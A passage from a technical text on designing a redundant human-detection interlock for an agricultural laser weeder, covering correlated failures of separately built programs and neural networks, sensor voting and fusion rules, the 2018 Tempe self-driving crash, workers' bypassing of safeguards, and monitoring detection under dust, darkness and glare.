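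The *Littlewood–Miller model* lets the two channels have different difficulties, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, because their developers used different methods:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance measures how much the two channels' hard cases overlap. If 1% of people are hard for a camera to detect and a different 1% are hard for a thermal sensor, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer people than independent channels would. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could be certain of having achieved it for a particular pair.

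### Programs written separately

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs fail independently when different people write them. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without contact with one another. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile.

In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Several programmers had made the same mistake when using an angle to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They allowed for 0 degrees but forgot 180.

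Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. Changing the language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

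Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but not those that a majority shared.

In both experiments, the programmers had the same specification and tended to make mistakes at the same difficult points. Separate teams building human detection would face the same risk if both worked from the instruction "detect an adult within 5 metres". Both channels might then miss a crawling child.

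### Neural networks trained separately

In the Wuppertal study, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined the same question for neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten categories, and varied what the two networks had in common. The table gives the correlation between their errors, where 1 means that both networks always fail on the same pictures.

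| The two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images, same design | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same training images, different design | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training images, same design | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Different training images, design and starting values | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using a different design barely changed the correlation, and using different training images reduced it only moderately. In the last row, when one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent.

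Even the moderate reduction brought no gain, because the networks with separate images were individually less accurate. The published averages imply that both networks misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, whether their images were shared or separate. For the photographs, joint errors rose from about 22% with shared images to about 26% with separate ones.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks deliberately to make different errors. On the letters, this could push the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving each of five networks a different viewing angle on three-dimensional digits worked better, producing an average correlation of 0.24 without any special training. For a laser, this favours adding a second sensor in another place over running a second network on the same camera.

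The networks' errors overlapped most on the letters they classified most confidently, where the correlation was close to 1 even for separately trained networks. On the least confident letters it was about 0.27. A designer therefore can't count on low confidence to reveal the misses that two networks share. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 test samples on which three much larger, independently trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although they used different components to process the image.

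For rare misses, the correlation and the beta factor are almost equal. With a correlation of 0.6, two channels that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 1,700, so the second channel would prevent only about 40% of the first one's misses. The 0.6 figure may not apply to human detection, because the Wuppertal networks made errors on roughly 10% to 35% of simple pictures, and a good human-detection channel would fail far less often and perhaps for other reasons.

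Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether different models fail on the same inputs. *HiBug2* (2025) looked for groups of pictures on which a model does badly. Object detectors, which are closest to what a laser needs, all did well and badly on the same cases. For three image classifiers, the worst tenth of the groups overlapped by only 31%. Networks that locate body joints often failed on people who were lying down, wearing black or crossing their legs.

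Buying the second network from another supplier may help somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors on average than pairs from the same family, but the ranges overlapped substantially for models of similar size. That study tested models on judging whether statements are true, not on images. A human supervisor differs more from the classifier than a second network does. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of people and vision models on distorted images and found agreement of 0.15 to 0.45 beyond chance, where 1 is complete agreement. But a human supervisor is much too slow to check every pulse.

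Proving that the channels are independent would greatly reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that two channels together miss fewer than 1 person in a million, a designer needs about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. If the channels are independent, the designer only needs to show that each misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per channel without a miss. For self-driving cars, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that independence would cut the test data from 1.5 trillion labelled pictures to 52 million in the best case. A correlation of just 0.01 would limit the reduction to a factor of about 100.

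But the designer first has to prove that the correlation is low enough, and by one calculation this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare.

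### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around part of this problem. They consider two channels, either of which can put a system into its safe state. Channel A is complicated and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning it will never fail however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so assessors estimate the probability that it is imperfect.

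The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The hard-wired backup did much less and didn't depend on software.

If $p_A$ is the chance that A fails on a demand and $p_B$ is the chance that B is imperfect, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

Multiplying the probabilities is justified here because imperfection is a permanent property of B's design, so a demand hard enough to make A fail can't make that design any worse. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

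A mistake above both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a shared part, could still make both fail. Adding a probability $C$ for this makes the bound roughly $C + p_A\,p_B$. If $C$ is 1 in 100,000, $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most about 1 demand in 50,000. Even if $p_A$ and $p_B$ each improve to 1 in 10,000, the bound stays slightly above 1 in 100,000, because it can never fall below $C$.

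The argument doesn't work for a network that recognises people, because there is no complete specification to check the network against. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". For such a channel $p_B$ is 1, and the bound is no better than for A alone. The network may still prevent injuries, but the bound doesn't reflect that benefit.

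Channel B could instead test a much simpler condition, such as whether every guard beam around the laser's path reaches its receiver, or whether the soil still returns an echo from the expected distance. Engineers can check logic this simple exhaustively. But to be perfect, the whole channel, including its sensors, must be free of dangerous failures, and meeting a specification doesn't guarantee that. For example, a light curtain with an error-free program is still imperfect if a hand can pass under its lowest beam.

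Designers therefore have to defend the claim that no part of a person can reach dangerous light without interrupting a signal. This is plausible for a short path inside a ring of guard beams, but hard to believe for an open field, where a wet stone can reflect the beam sideways. Littlewood and Rushby also leave hardware failures out of their calculation because they expect them to be rare compared with design faults, but a machine that shakes and collects dust all day needs a separate allowance for them.

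In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but only extremely rarely. This standard is more realistic for a sensor, but still far beyond what anyone has shown for a network that recognises people.

### Measuring the overlap

Designers can measure the dependence between two channels directly. With the laser disabled, they have people walk, crouch and lie near the machine in realistic conditions, and they record each channel's output before the interlock combines the two. They then compare the outputs with a separate record of where everybody was, such as a written log. Ordinary operating records aren't enough, because when both channels miss someone, they agree, and the records don't show the miss.

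The figure to calculate is the share of A's misses that B also misses:

$$s = \frac{\text{people missed by both}}{\text{people missed by A}}.$$

If the channels are independent, $s$, the share of people missed by A whom B also misses, is close to B's overall miss rate. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters A misses 40 people, B misses 50, and both miss 12 of the same people. Then $s$ is 12/40, or 30%, while B's overall miss rate is 0.5%, so B is 60 times as likely to miss someone whom A has missed as it is to miss people overall.

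Testing the human-detection channel against the targeting classifier requires cases where the classifier misses a person and the machine requests a pulse that would hit them. These should be rare, so the designers may have to provoke them with muddy boots, gloved hands among seedlings and patterned clothing. The result then applies to those scenes, not to an average day. Each encounter should count once, however many images it produces.

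A small sample of A's misses can be misleading. If A misses 10 people and B detects them all, the true share of A's misses that B would also miss could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% requires 59 misses by A, with B detecting the person every time.

The share can also fall because A gets worse. If A misses 240 people in the same trial, while the number missed by both channels stays at 12, $s$ drops from 30% to 5%. The channels look much more independent, but the same 12 people go undetected, so the test also has to report the number missed by both.

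## What the interlock does when sensors disagree

Sensors that miss different people protect better than sensors that miss the same people, but they also disagree more often. Suppose a weeder's thermal camera detects a warm shape beside the crop row, its safety scanner detects nothing, and its targeting classifier identifies a weed there with 98% confidence. The warm shape could be the hand of someone kneeling below the scanner's plane, or a stone warmed by the sun.

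The 98% doesn't help settle this, because there can be a hand beside a real weed. The outcome therefore depends on how the interlock combines the readings from the thermal camera and the scanner.

### Voting rules

Suppose the thermal camera detects a person and the scanner does not. If any one sensor can stop the laser, the beam stays off. If all sensors must agree to stop it, the laser can fire. If two of three must agree, the result depends on the third sensor, such as a radar. The interlock could also combine the readings into one probability. If the thermal camera gives a 90% chance of a person and the scanner gives 5%, the average is 47.5%, and an interlock that stops the laser at 50% would let it fire.

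The table compares the voting rules for channels that each miss 1% of people and report a nonexistent person in 0.1% of firing cycles. It assumes all these errors are independent. The last column applies the rates to the commercial weeder's 8,000 pulses a minute.

| Rule for stopping | Missed persons | False stops | On the weeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 0.1% | 8 a minute |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% | 16 a minute |
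| Both of two | 2% | 0.0001% | 1 every two hours |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 3 every two hours |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 24 a minute |

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains the symmetry between false stops and missed stops in industrial shutdown systems. If $M$ of $N$ channels must report a person before the machine stops, $M$ wrong reports cause a false stop, and $N-M+1$ channels failing to report a person who is there cause a missed stop. Raising $M$ therefore makes false stops rarer and missed stops more common.

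For a weeder, letting either channel stop the laser works better than requiring both to agree before stopping. Sixteen false stops a minute make the weeder miss 0.2% of the weeds, but requiring agreement would let the laser fire at 200 times as many people.

Two of three is a good compromise when the sensors' errors are independent, with few misses and hardly any false stops. Process plants often use it for identical sensors that fail at random. But its advantage shrinks if the errors have common causes, such as a cloud of dust that triggers several sensors at once. If 5% of each channel's false reports also occur in the others, the weeder has about 25 false stops an hour instead of 1.4. Ye notes that such common causes usually account for nearly all false stops when two or more channels must agree.

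A majority vote also works badly for sensors that detect different things. If a radar detects a worker behind leaves that block both the camera and the scanner, the other two outvote it, although it was installed to find hidden people. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar conclusion for self-driving cars, that ordinary majority voting doesn't suit different systems because they give inconsistent outputs even when both work.

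A failed sensor can also change the voting rule, as *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes for two-of-three systems. In a weeder, if one sensor sticks at "person", either of the other two can stop the laser on its own. If it sticks at "clear", both of the others must detect the person, and the miss rate rises from 0.03% to 2%.

Designers also have to check what a product's label means. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, a 1oo2D ("one out of two with diagnostics") arrangement normally stops the machine only if both channels demand it, although the name suggests that either channel is enough. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* points this out and adds that other documents use the name differently.

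The either-channel rule can also apply to individual directions. Fu and colleagues describe a car designed to drive only through space that both of its channels report as free. A laser could likewise be restricted to firing in directions that every channel reports as clear. A radar that locates a person to within half a metre would then block a wide range of directions, even if a camera located the person more precisely.

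### Fusion before the decision

*Fusion* merges the sensors' signals or scores into one estimate, which determines whether the machine stops. The best evidence for it comes from *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021). They trained one pedestrian detector on colour pictures and another on thermal ones, then combined their scores on 2,252 pairs of road pictures taken by day and night. The table gives the share of people missed, averaged over a standard range of false-alarm settings.

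| Method | People missed |
|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 18.7% |
| Thermal camera alone | 19.0% |
| Average of the two scores | 19.5% |
| Higher of the two scores | 10.8% |
| Bayesian combination | 8.5% |

Averaging did worse than either camera alone, because a confident detection lost part of its score whenever the other detector was less sure. Taking the higher score resembles the either-channel rule, and it removed more than 40% of the misses. The Bayesian method did better still. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two pictures, it calculates

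$$P(\text{person} \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{P(\text{person} \mid x_1)\,P(\text{person} \mid x_2)}{P(\text{person})}.$$

Suppose people appear in 1% of scenes and two cameras each estimate a 30% chance that a person is present. With a threshold of 50%, neither camera would stop the laser alone. The formula combines their estimates into a 95% chance, because two independent hints of something so rare are unlikely to be a coincidence. Fusion can therefore find people whom separate vetoes miss. When one detector finds nothing, the method leaves the other's score unchanged, so a single detector can still stop the laser if its score is above the threshold.

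The formula assumes that the two pictures are independent once it is known whether a person is there. Chen and colleagues found that the method still helped when this wasn't true. But they tested no people who were partly hidden or very small in the picture, so the percentages may not hold for a worker crouching among crops.

Other kinds of fusion can cancel a correct warning. Many networks learn how to combine colour and thermal pictures, usually from training sets in which almost every person shows up in the thermal picture. In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) suspected that such networks learn to treat "no heat" as "no person". They tested this with 1,000 picture pairs that included people behind glass or in heat-insulating clothing, who were clearly visible in colour but not in thermal.

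Four existing detectors scored between 4 and 37 out of 100 on these pictures, although one of them had missed only about 9% of people in the standard test. Changing how that detector was trained, without adding any such pictures to its training data, raised its score from 22 to 70. *MSCoTDet* (2024) reports the same bias towards thermal pictures and says the resulting failures are common in real-world data. On a farm, a detector with this bias might miss a worker behind a greenhouse wall whom an ordinary colour detector would find.

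Fusion rules written by hand can make the same mistake. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance program, in simulation. Except at low speed, Openpilot's fusion rule ignored the radar unless the camera was more than 50% confident that something was ahead. In one run, a cyclist cut in front of the car, 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reported an object at 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was too low, so the fused output showed nothing ahead and the car hit the cyclist.

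Zhong and colleagues tested two sensor-fusion methods and found more than 150 crashes caused by fusion. To confirm the cause, they reran each crash with a rule that always chose the most accurate sensor, and counted only the crashes that this rule prevented. No real car could use that rule, because it requires knowing the true position. A laser can instead follow the most cautious sensor, because a false stop only makes a weeder miss a weed.

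A designer can keep the benefit of fusion by making the fused estimate an extra veto. With $\tau$ as the stopping threshold, the interlock treats the path as clear only if

$$p_1 < \tau, \quad p_2 < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{fused}} < \tau.$$

The fused estimate can then stop additional pulses but can never release one that a single sensor has blocked.

### Delays, flicker and people who vanish

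Working sensors disagree briefly whenever someone arrives, because they respond at different speeds and cover slightly different areas. Suppose a thermal camera detects a walker almost at once, while the scanner's software needs two sweeps of 120 milliseconds each. If the scanner's field also starts 30 centimetres closer to the machine, the walker needs another 190 milliseconds to reach it. The scanner can then lag by 430 milliseconds even though both sensors are working properly. A *tolerance window* of half a second would allow for this lag.

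The window should delay only the conclusion that a sensor may be faulty. The interlock must still shut off the beam at the first report of a person. If it waited half a second for the scanner to confirm the detection, the person could walk 80 centimetres.

A detector can also miss a person in one picture and find them in the next. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the detector finds a standing person in nine out of ten, it misses that person about three times a second. If the interlock re-enabled the laser after the first picture without a detection, the laser could fire while the person was still there. The interlock should therefore stop the laser as soon as a person is detected, and allow it to fire again only after a hold time without detections.

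Keeping the laser off for a tenth of a second after a person is last detected would cover most random gaps in detection, but someone who crouches behind the crop can stay hidden for a minute, so a timer alone isn't safe. Where the person disappeared matters more, because someone last detected crossing the edge of the view has probably left it, while someone who disappears in the middle is probably still there.

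In the second case, the interlock should treat the person as present and possibly walking. It can enlarge the no-fire zone by 1.6 metres for every second since the last detection, until the zone covers the whole working area and the machine stops. It should stop treating the person as present only when a sensor that could detect them has a clear view of the enlarged zone and finds nobody, or when a worker has checked.

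A hold time makes each false stop last longer. With 16 false stops a minute, a one-second hold after each would keep all 24 lasers off for more than a fifth of the time. If only the two lasers nearest the reported position had to stop, the weeder would lose about 2% of its work. Stopping only those two is safe only if the housing contains the reflections from the other 22.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had tracked her for more than five seconds. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Investigators from the NTSB, the US transport safety agency, reconstructed what the software did:

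| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar classified her as "other", an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | The label changed back to "other" |
| 1.2 s | The label became "bicycle" again, now in the car's path |
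| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had no record of her movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software expected her to travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

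The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because it was worried about false alarms. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the human driver was supposed to take over, but the driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. After the delay, the system could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

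Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off because the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from both systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

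The software kept changing its classification of the object, but it detected something throughout. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue that networks for self-driving cars wrongly combine detecting an object with identifying it, so a car can fail to avoid an object because the network misidentified it. They propose a separate safety layer that checks only whether an obstacle exists, uses software simple enough to verify, and can override the network.

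A laser interlock needs the same separation. If a tracked object's label changes from "person" to "sack", the object should keep its position history and its no-fire zone. The interlock shouldn't copy Uber's delay, because in one second the weeder fires about 133 pulses and a person walks 1.6 metres. The problem with the brakes doesn't arise, because two commands to stop a laser can't conflict.

After the crash, Uber kept each object's position history when its label changed, left Volvo's emergency braking on and gradually removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a single 1.6-kilometre loop at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

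### When disagreement means a fault

A mismatch that outlasts the tolerance window may mean that a sensor has failed. The interlock should then record the raw sensor data, each channel's output, the time and the direction of aim. One possible set of responses is:

| Mismatch | Laser | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Up to half a second | Off, then resumes after the hold time | None |
| Longer, but it clears | Off until every channel reports "clear" | Log and count it |
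| Ten seconds at one spot, or too many in an hour | Lockout | A person inspects the machine |

An interlock with two channels can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree, as Analog Devices notes. If the thermal camera keeps reporting a person where the scanner finds nobody, the camera may be detecting a hot exhaust pipe, or mud may be covering the scanner. The second possibility is more dangerous, so ignoring the camera as noisy would be a mistake, whereas a lockout makes someone check both sensors.

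Counting a channel's false reports reveals slower changes. A channel with false reports in 0.1% of cycles should produce about eight a minute, and a count of thirty or zero would almost never happen by chance. A channel with unusually few false reports may have stopped detecting people.

Sensors that fail from a common cause may still agree. Hokstad observes in *Probability of Failure on demand (PFD)* that comparing channels may catch a different share of common-cause failures than of independent ones.

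An inspection will often find nothing broken. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which a self-driving car in California handed control to its driver or the driver took over. Limits of the system's abilities, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian in rain, caused five times as many cases as faults did. The maker of a weeder should therefore study the recordings even if the hardware passes every test.

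Developers can also use the recordings to improve the machine. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer reports every error it catches so that developers can correct the network. A weeder's maker could correct the targeting classifier in the same way. But retraining two human-detection channels until they agree would be risky, because both could learn to miss the same people.

### If people switch the interlock off

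The main objection to a strict veto is that false stops annoy people until they bypass the interlock. Ye gives this as a reason to limit false stops in industrial plants, and also cites the mistakes people make when they restart equipment.

Bypassing safeguards is common. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey in which Germany's social accident insurance questioned 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines (17% for particular tasks and 10% permanently). In woodworking and metalworking, the figure was 40%. About a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident that had resulted at a company they worked for or supervised.

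These figures are estimates from people who chose to take part, not inspection results. According to DGUV, an earlier report based on around 1,000 experts put the share at 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. The two surveys reached different people, so the difference in their figures doesn't prove that bypassing has declined.

Even a little bypassing can cancel the safety gained from a stricter voting rule. In the first table, an interlock that either of two channels can trigger misses 0.01% of people, and a two-of-three interlock misses 0.03%. If false stops led a crew to bypass the two-channel interlock for just one working hour in 5,000, both interlocks would miss the same share of people. The objection is therefore serious, and a designer who ignores false stops makes the machine less safe.

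But the survey doesn't show that false stops are the main cause of bypassing. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. KAN (2012), a publication of the German commission for workplace safety standards, explains that many machines have no safe way to do these jobs with the safeguards on. On machines that do, the safeguards often block the view or slow the work. Respondents also estimated that bypassing affected 33% of machines where managers tolerated it, compared with 23% elsewhere.

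People also seem more likely to defeat a safeguard that gets in their way. About 45% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with a safety switch, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers being less of a hindrance.

A designer can therefore reduce the annoyance without weakening the veto. Better sensors produce fewer false reports, narrower zones stop fewer lasers, and automatic recovery after a brief detection spares the crew a manual reset. Cutting each channel's false reports from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the weeder's false stops from 16 a minute to fewer than 2, and no more people would be missed if the improvement came from a better sensor rather than a higher threshold. The remedy respondents chose most often, at 72%, was "intelligent safeguards", including cameras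 that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect bypassing.

The weeder needs a separate mode for setup and troubleshooting. In this mode, a worker could align the mirrors with a weak, visible guide beam while the safety shutter blocks the main laser. The worker would then have little reason to defeat the interlock to see where the beam lands.

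## What the interlock does when recognition degrades

A detector blinded by dust reports that nobody is present, just as a working detector does when the field is empty. The interlock should grant a permit only in the second case, but it receives the same result in both. Comparing sensors doesn't help if dust has blinded all of them, because they will all report that nobody is present.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) took a network trained to find people in daylight drone pictures and tested it on 300 real pictures taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of the 759 people. Its output for the other pictures looked just like its output for empty ground, so it gave no sign that it was failing.

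How much a "no person" result is worth depends on the detector's *recall*, the share of people it finds. If $p$ is the chance that someone is there before the check and $R$ is the recall, the chance that someone is there after the detector reports nobody is

$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{nobody reported}) = \frac{p\,(1-R)}{1-pR},$$

ignoring false detections. Suppose $p$ is 1 in 100. A detector that finds 89% of people lowers the chance to about 1 in 900. One that finds 6% lowers it only to 1 in 106, and a blind one leaves it at 1 in 100. The human-detection channel therefore has to show that it could have found someone before it reports "clear" instead of "unknown".

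### What dust, darkness and shaking do to detection

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also added simulated dust, smoke and other effects to drone pictures of actors playing lost or injured people outdoors. They ran three detectors of different designs, each with the settings that worked best in clear weather. The table shows the strongest version of each effect, except where it gives a light level.

| Condition | People found |
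|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 88–89% |
| Rain | 78–86% |
| Sun glare off water | 63–67% |
| Shaking camera | 33–48% |
| Smoke | 30–39% |
| A third of the normal light | 18–42% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| 1/22 of the normal light (dim dusk) | 0% |

The exact figures won't apply to a weeder, whose cameras are closer to people and work in real dust. But a detector that works well at noon can become useless by evening even if no part fails.

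Darkness is the easiest of these conditions to handle, because a cheap light sensor can measure it and the interlock can block firing below the lowest light level at which the channel passed its tests. Extra training is less dependable. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors on moderately darkened pictures, the best one found 19% of people in the simulated dusk, up from none, but only 4 of 759 people in the real night pictures. A weeder's own lighting doesn't solve this, because it lights the crop under the housing, while people approach over the unlit ground around it.

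Low sun can hide people and cause false detections. In the glare test, one detector's false detections rose from 33 to 655. A tractor turns around at the end of each row, so the sun may blind its front camera on one row and its rear camera on the next. The interlock therefore has to check each camera separately.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the lightest fog tested caused about a third of the total drop in detection accuracy. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that fog mostly makes detectors miss objects rather than report false ones. Both studies used drones as targets, but fog also hides people by reducing their contrast with the background. An interlock that responded only once fog had obscured half the view would therefore respond too late.

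A dense dust cloud reflects lidar pulses and can look like a solid object. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes two remedies for building sites. The lidar can record the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, which preserves more of the ground behind the cloud, and software can delete weak echoes above the ground. In the paper's example, the filter kept a mannequin behind the dust. But the ground seen through the dust also returned weak echoes, so the filter could delete the echoes from a person in dark clothing there. A laser interlock should treat the deleted points as "unknown", not as empty space.

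The laser itself creates smoke, because a burning weed releases a puff directly in front of any sensor aimed along the beam. A fan can clear the puff between pulses, and the interlock should block the next pulse until the smoke has cleared. If smoke continues after the beam is off, something is probably on fire and the machine should call a person.

Vibration blurs camera images, and poor light makes the blur worse. If a camera moves at 1 metre a second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image blurs by 1 centimetre. With a third of the light, the camera needs three times the exposure, and the blur grows to 3 centimetres, which is wider than a finger.

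### Showing that the channel could have seen someone

Each of the following checks covers a different part of the path from the scene to the channel's output.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that blinks in a changing pattern | Covered window, turned camera, frozen picture, thick dust | Mud elsewhere on the window; a network that fails on people |
| Test picture fed into the software | Crashed software, wrong settings, stuck output | Everything in front of the software, such as mud |
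| Physical test target | Most faults from window to output | Faults that begin after the test; people who look unlike the target |
| Contrast and sharpness | Darkness, glare, fog, poor focus | A person who blends into the background |
| Window-dirt sensor | Mud or water on the glass | Dust and fog beyond the glass |
| Frame counter and time stamp | Frozen, lost or late pictures | A fresh picture that shows nothing useful |
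| Known background | Blocked view, blindness, unexpected objects | Objects too small or flat to change the background |

Railways already use markers at some level crossings, where radar checks for people and vehicles before a train may pass. According to Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings*, installers can put reflectors at the edges of the crossing, and the radar uses their echoes to monitor both the area and itself. If an echo disappears, either something is in the way or the radar has failed, and the train has to wait in both cases.

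A marker can also show how far the sensor can see. In evenly spread dust or fog, an object's contrast falls by the same factor over each metre. If a marker at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $c$ of its clear-air contrast, and the detector needs at least a fraction $c_{\min}$ to find a person, then people are detectable out to

$$r = d\,\frac{\ln c_{\min}}{\ln c}.$$

For example, if a marker 2 metres away has lost half its contrast and the detector needs at least a quarter of the original contrast, the detector's range is 4 metres. At 8 metres, 6% of the contrast is left. A marker on the housing, 30 centimetres from the lens, would still have 90% of its contrast in the same dust, so it would be almost useless for judging visibility at 8 metres. Markers should be as far away as the people the channel has to detect, for instance on a boom.

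They should also be no easier to detect than a person. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a lidar could reliably detect the 5-centimetre reflective strips of a safety vest only out to about 3.6 metres. A reflector four times as wide would return an echo from about 14 metres, where the lidar could easily miss the vest.

Contrast alone is a poor guide to how many people a detector will find. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, the strongest smoke and dust reduced the images' overall contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. Designers therefore have to measure $c_{\min}$ in each kind of haze and use the strictest value. An image can also have good overall contrast when one object in it has none. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) cite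 the 2016 Tesla accident in which neither the driver nor the Autopilot system recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky.

Test pictures have a similar weakness, because the network will probably find a sharp image of a person pasted into a fog-grey picture even if it would miss a real person standing in the fog. A heated, person-sized panel that swings into view tests the whole channel, but only from time to time. If the weeder runs this test at the end of each row and a row takes five minutes, a fault just after the test could affect 40,000 pulses before the next one, so the panel is useful only alongside checks that run with every picture. An observatory can test its aircraft detector in a similar way, with a simulated transponder signal.

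A known background gives the strongest evidence, because the sensor can use it to confirm that the path is clear. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes a two-lens camera system that compares the measured shape of a crossing with its shape when empty. The system leaves out image patches with too little brightness variation to match. A laser interlock would have to treat those patches as blocked. A weeder constantly moves over new ground, so it can't store the shape of the field and has to rely on the soil's expected distance instead.

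Another sensor, such as radar, can also provide a reference. Dust and fog scatter radar waves less than light because radar waves are much longer. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a navigation method that compares the points found by lidar and radar. When the overlap shrinks, the method treats the lidar as degraded and relies on the radar. A weeder could use the same comparison to withdraw permits if enough fixed objects are in view of both sensors.

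### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

All these checks can pass while the network still misses a person in a hooded spray suit, because it has never been trained on one. Researchers have built monitors that try to recognise when a network is outside the conditions it can handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds on a network that finds runways in simulated pictures from landing aircraft:

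- The *operating-conditions monitor* checks declared limits. Here these were the aircraft's position and angle; for a weeder they could be light level, speed and tilt.
- The *input monitor* measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects a picture if any value is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The *model monitor* looks inside the network. It stores the range of internal values that accompany correct detections and rejects a result that falls outside it.

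The network made an error on 20% of the test pictures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Pictures wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 16% |
| Input | 20% | 15% |
| Model | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 48% | 31% |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them worked better than relying on any one. But together they still accepted about half of the errors, and they rejected nearly a third of all pictures even though the network had been right about them. At that rate, the commercial weeder would needlessly withhold about 2,500 of its 8,000 pulses a minute. Dario and colleagues consider such losses too high for safety-critical use.

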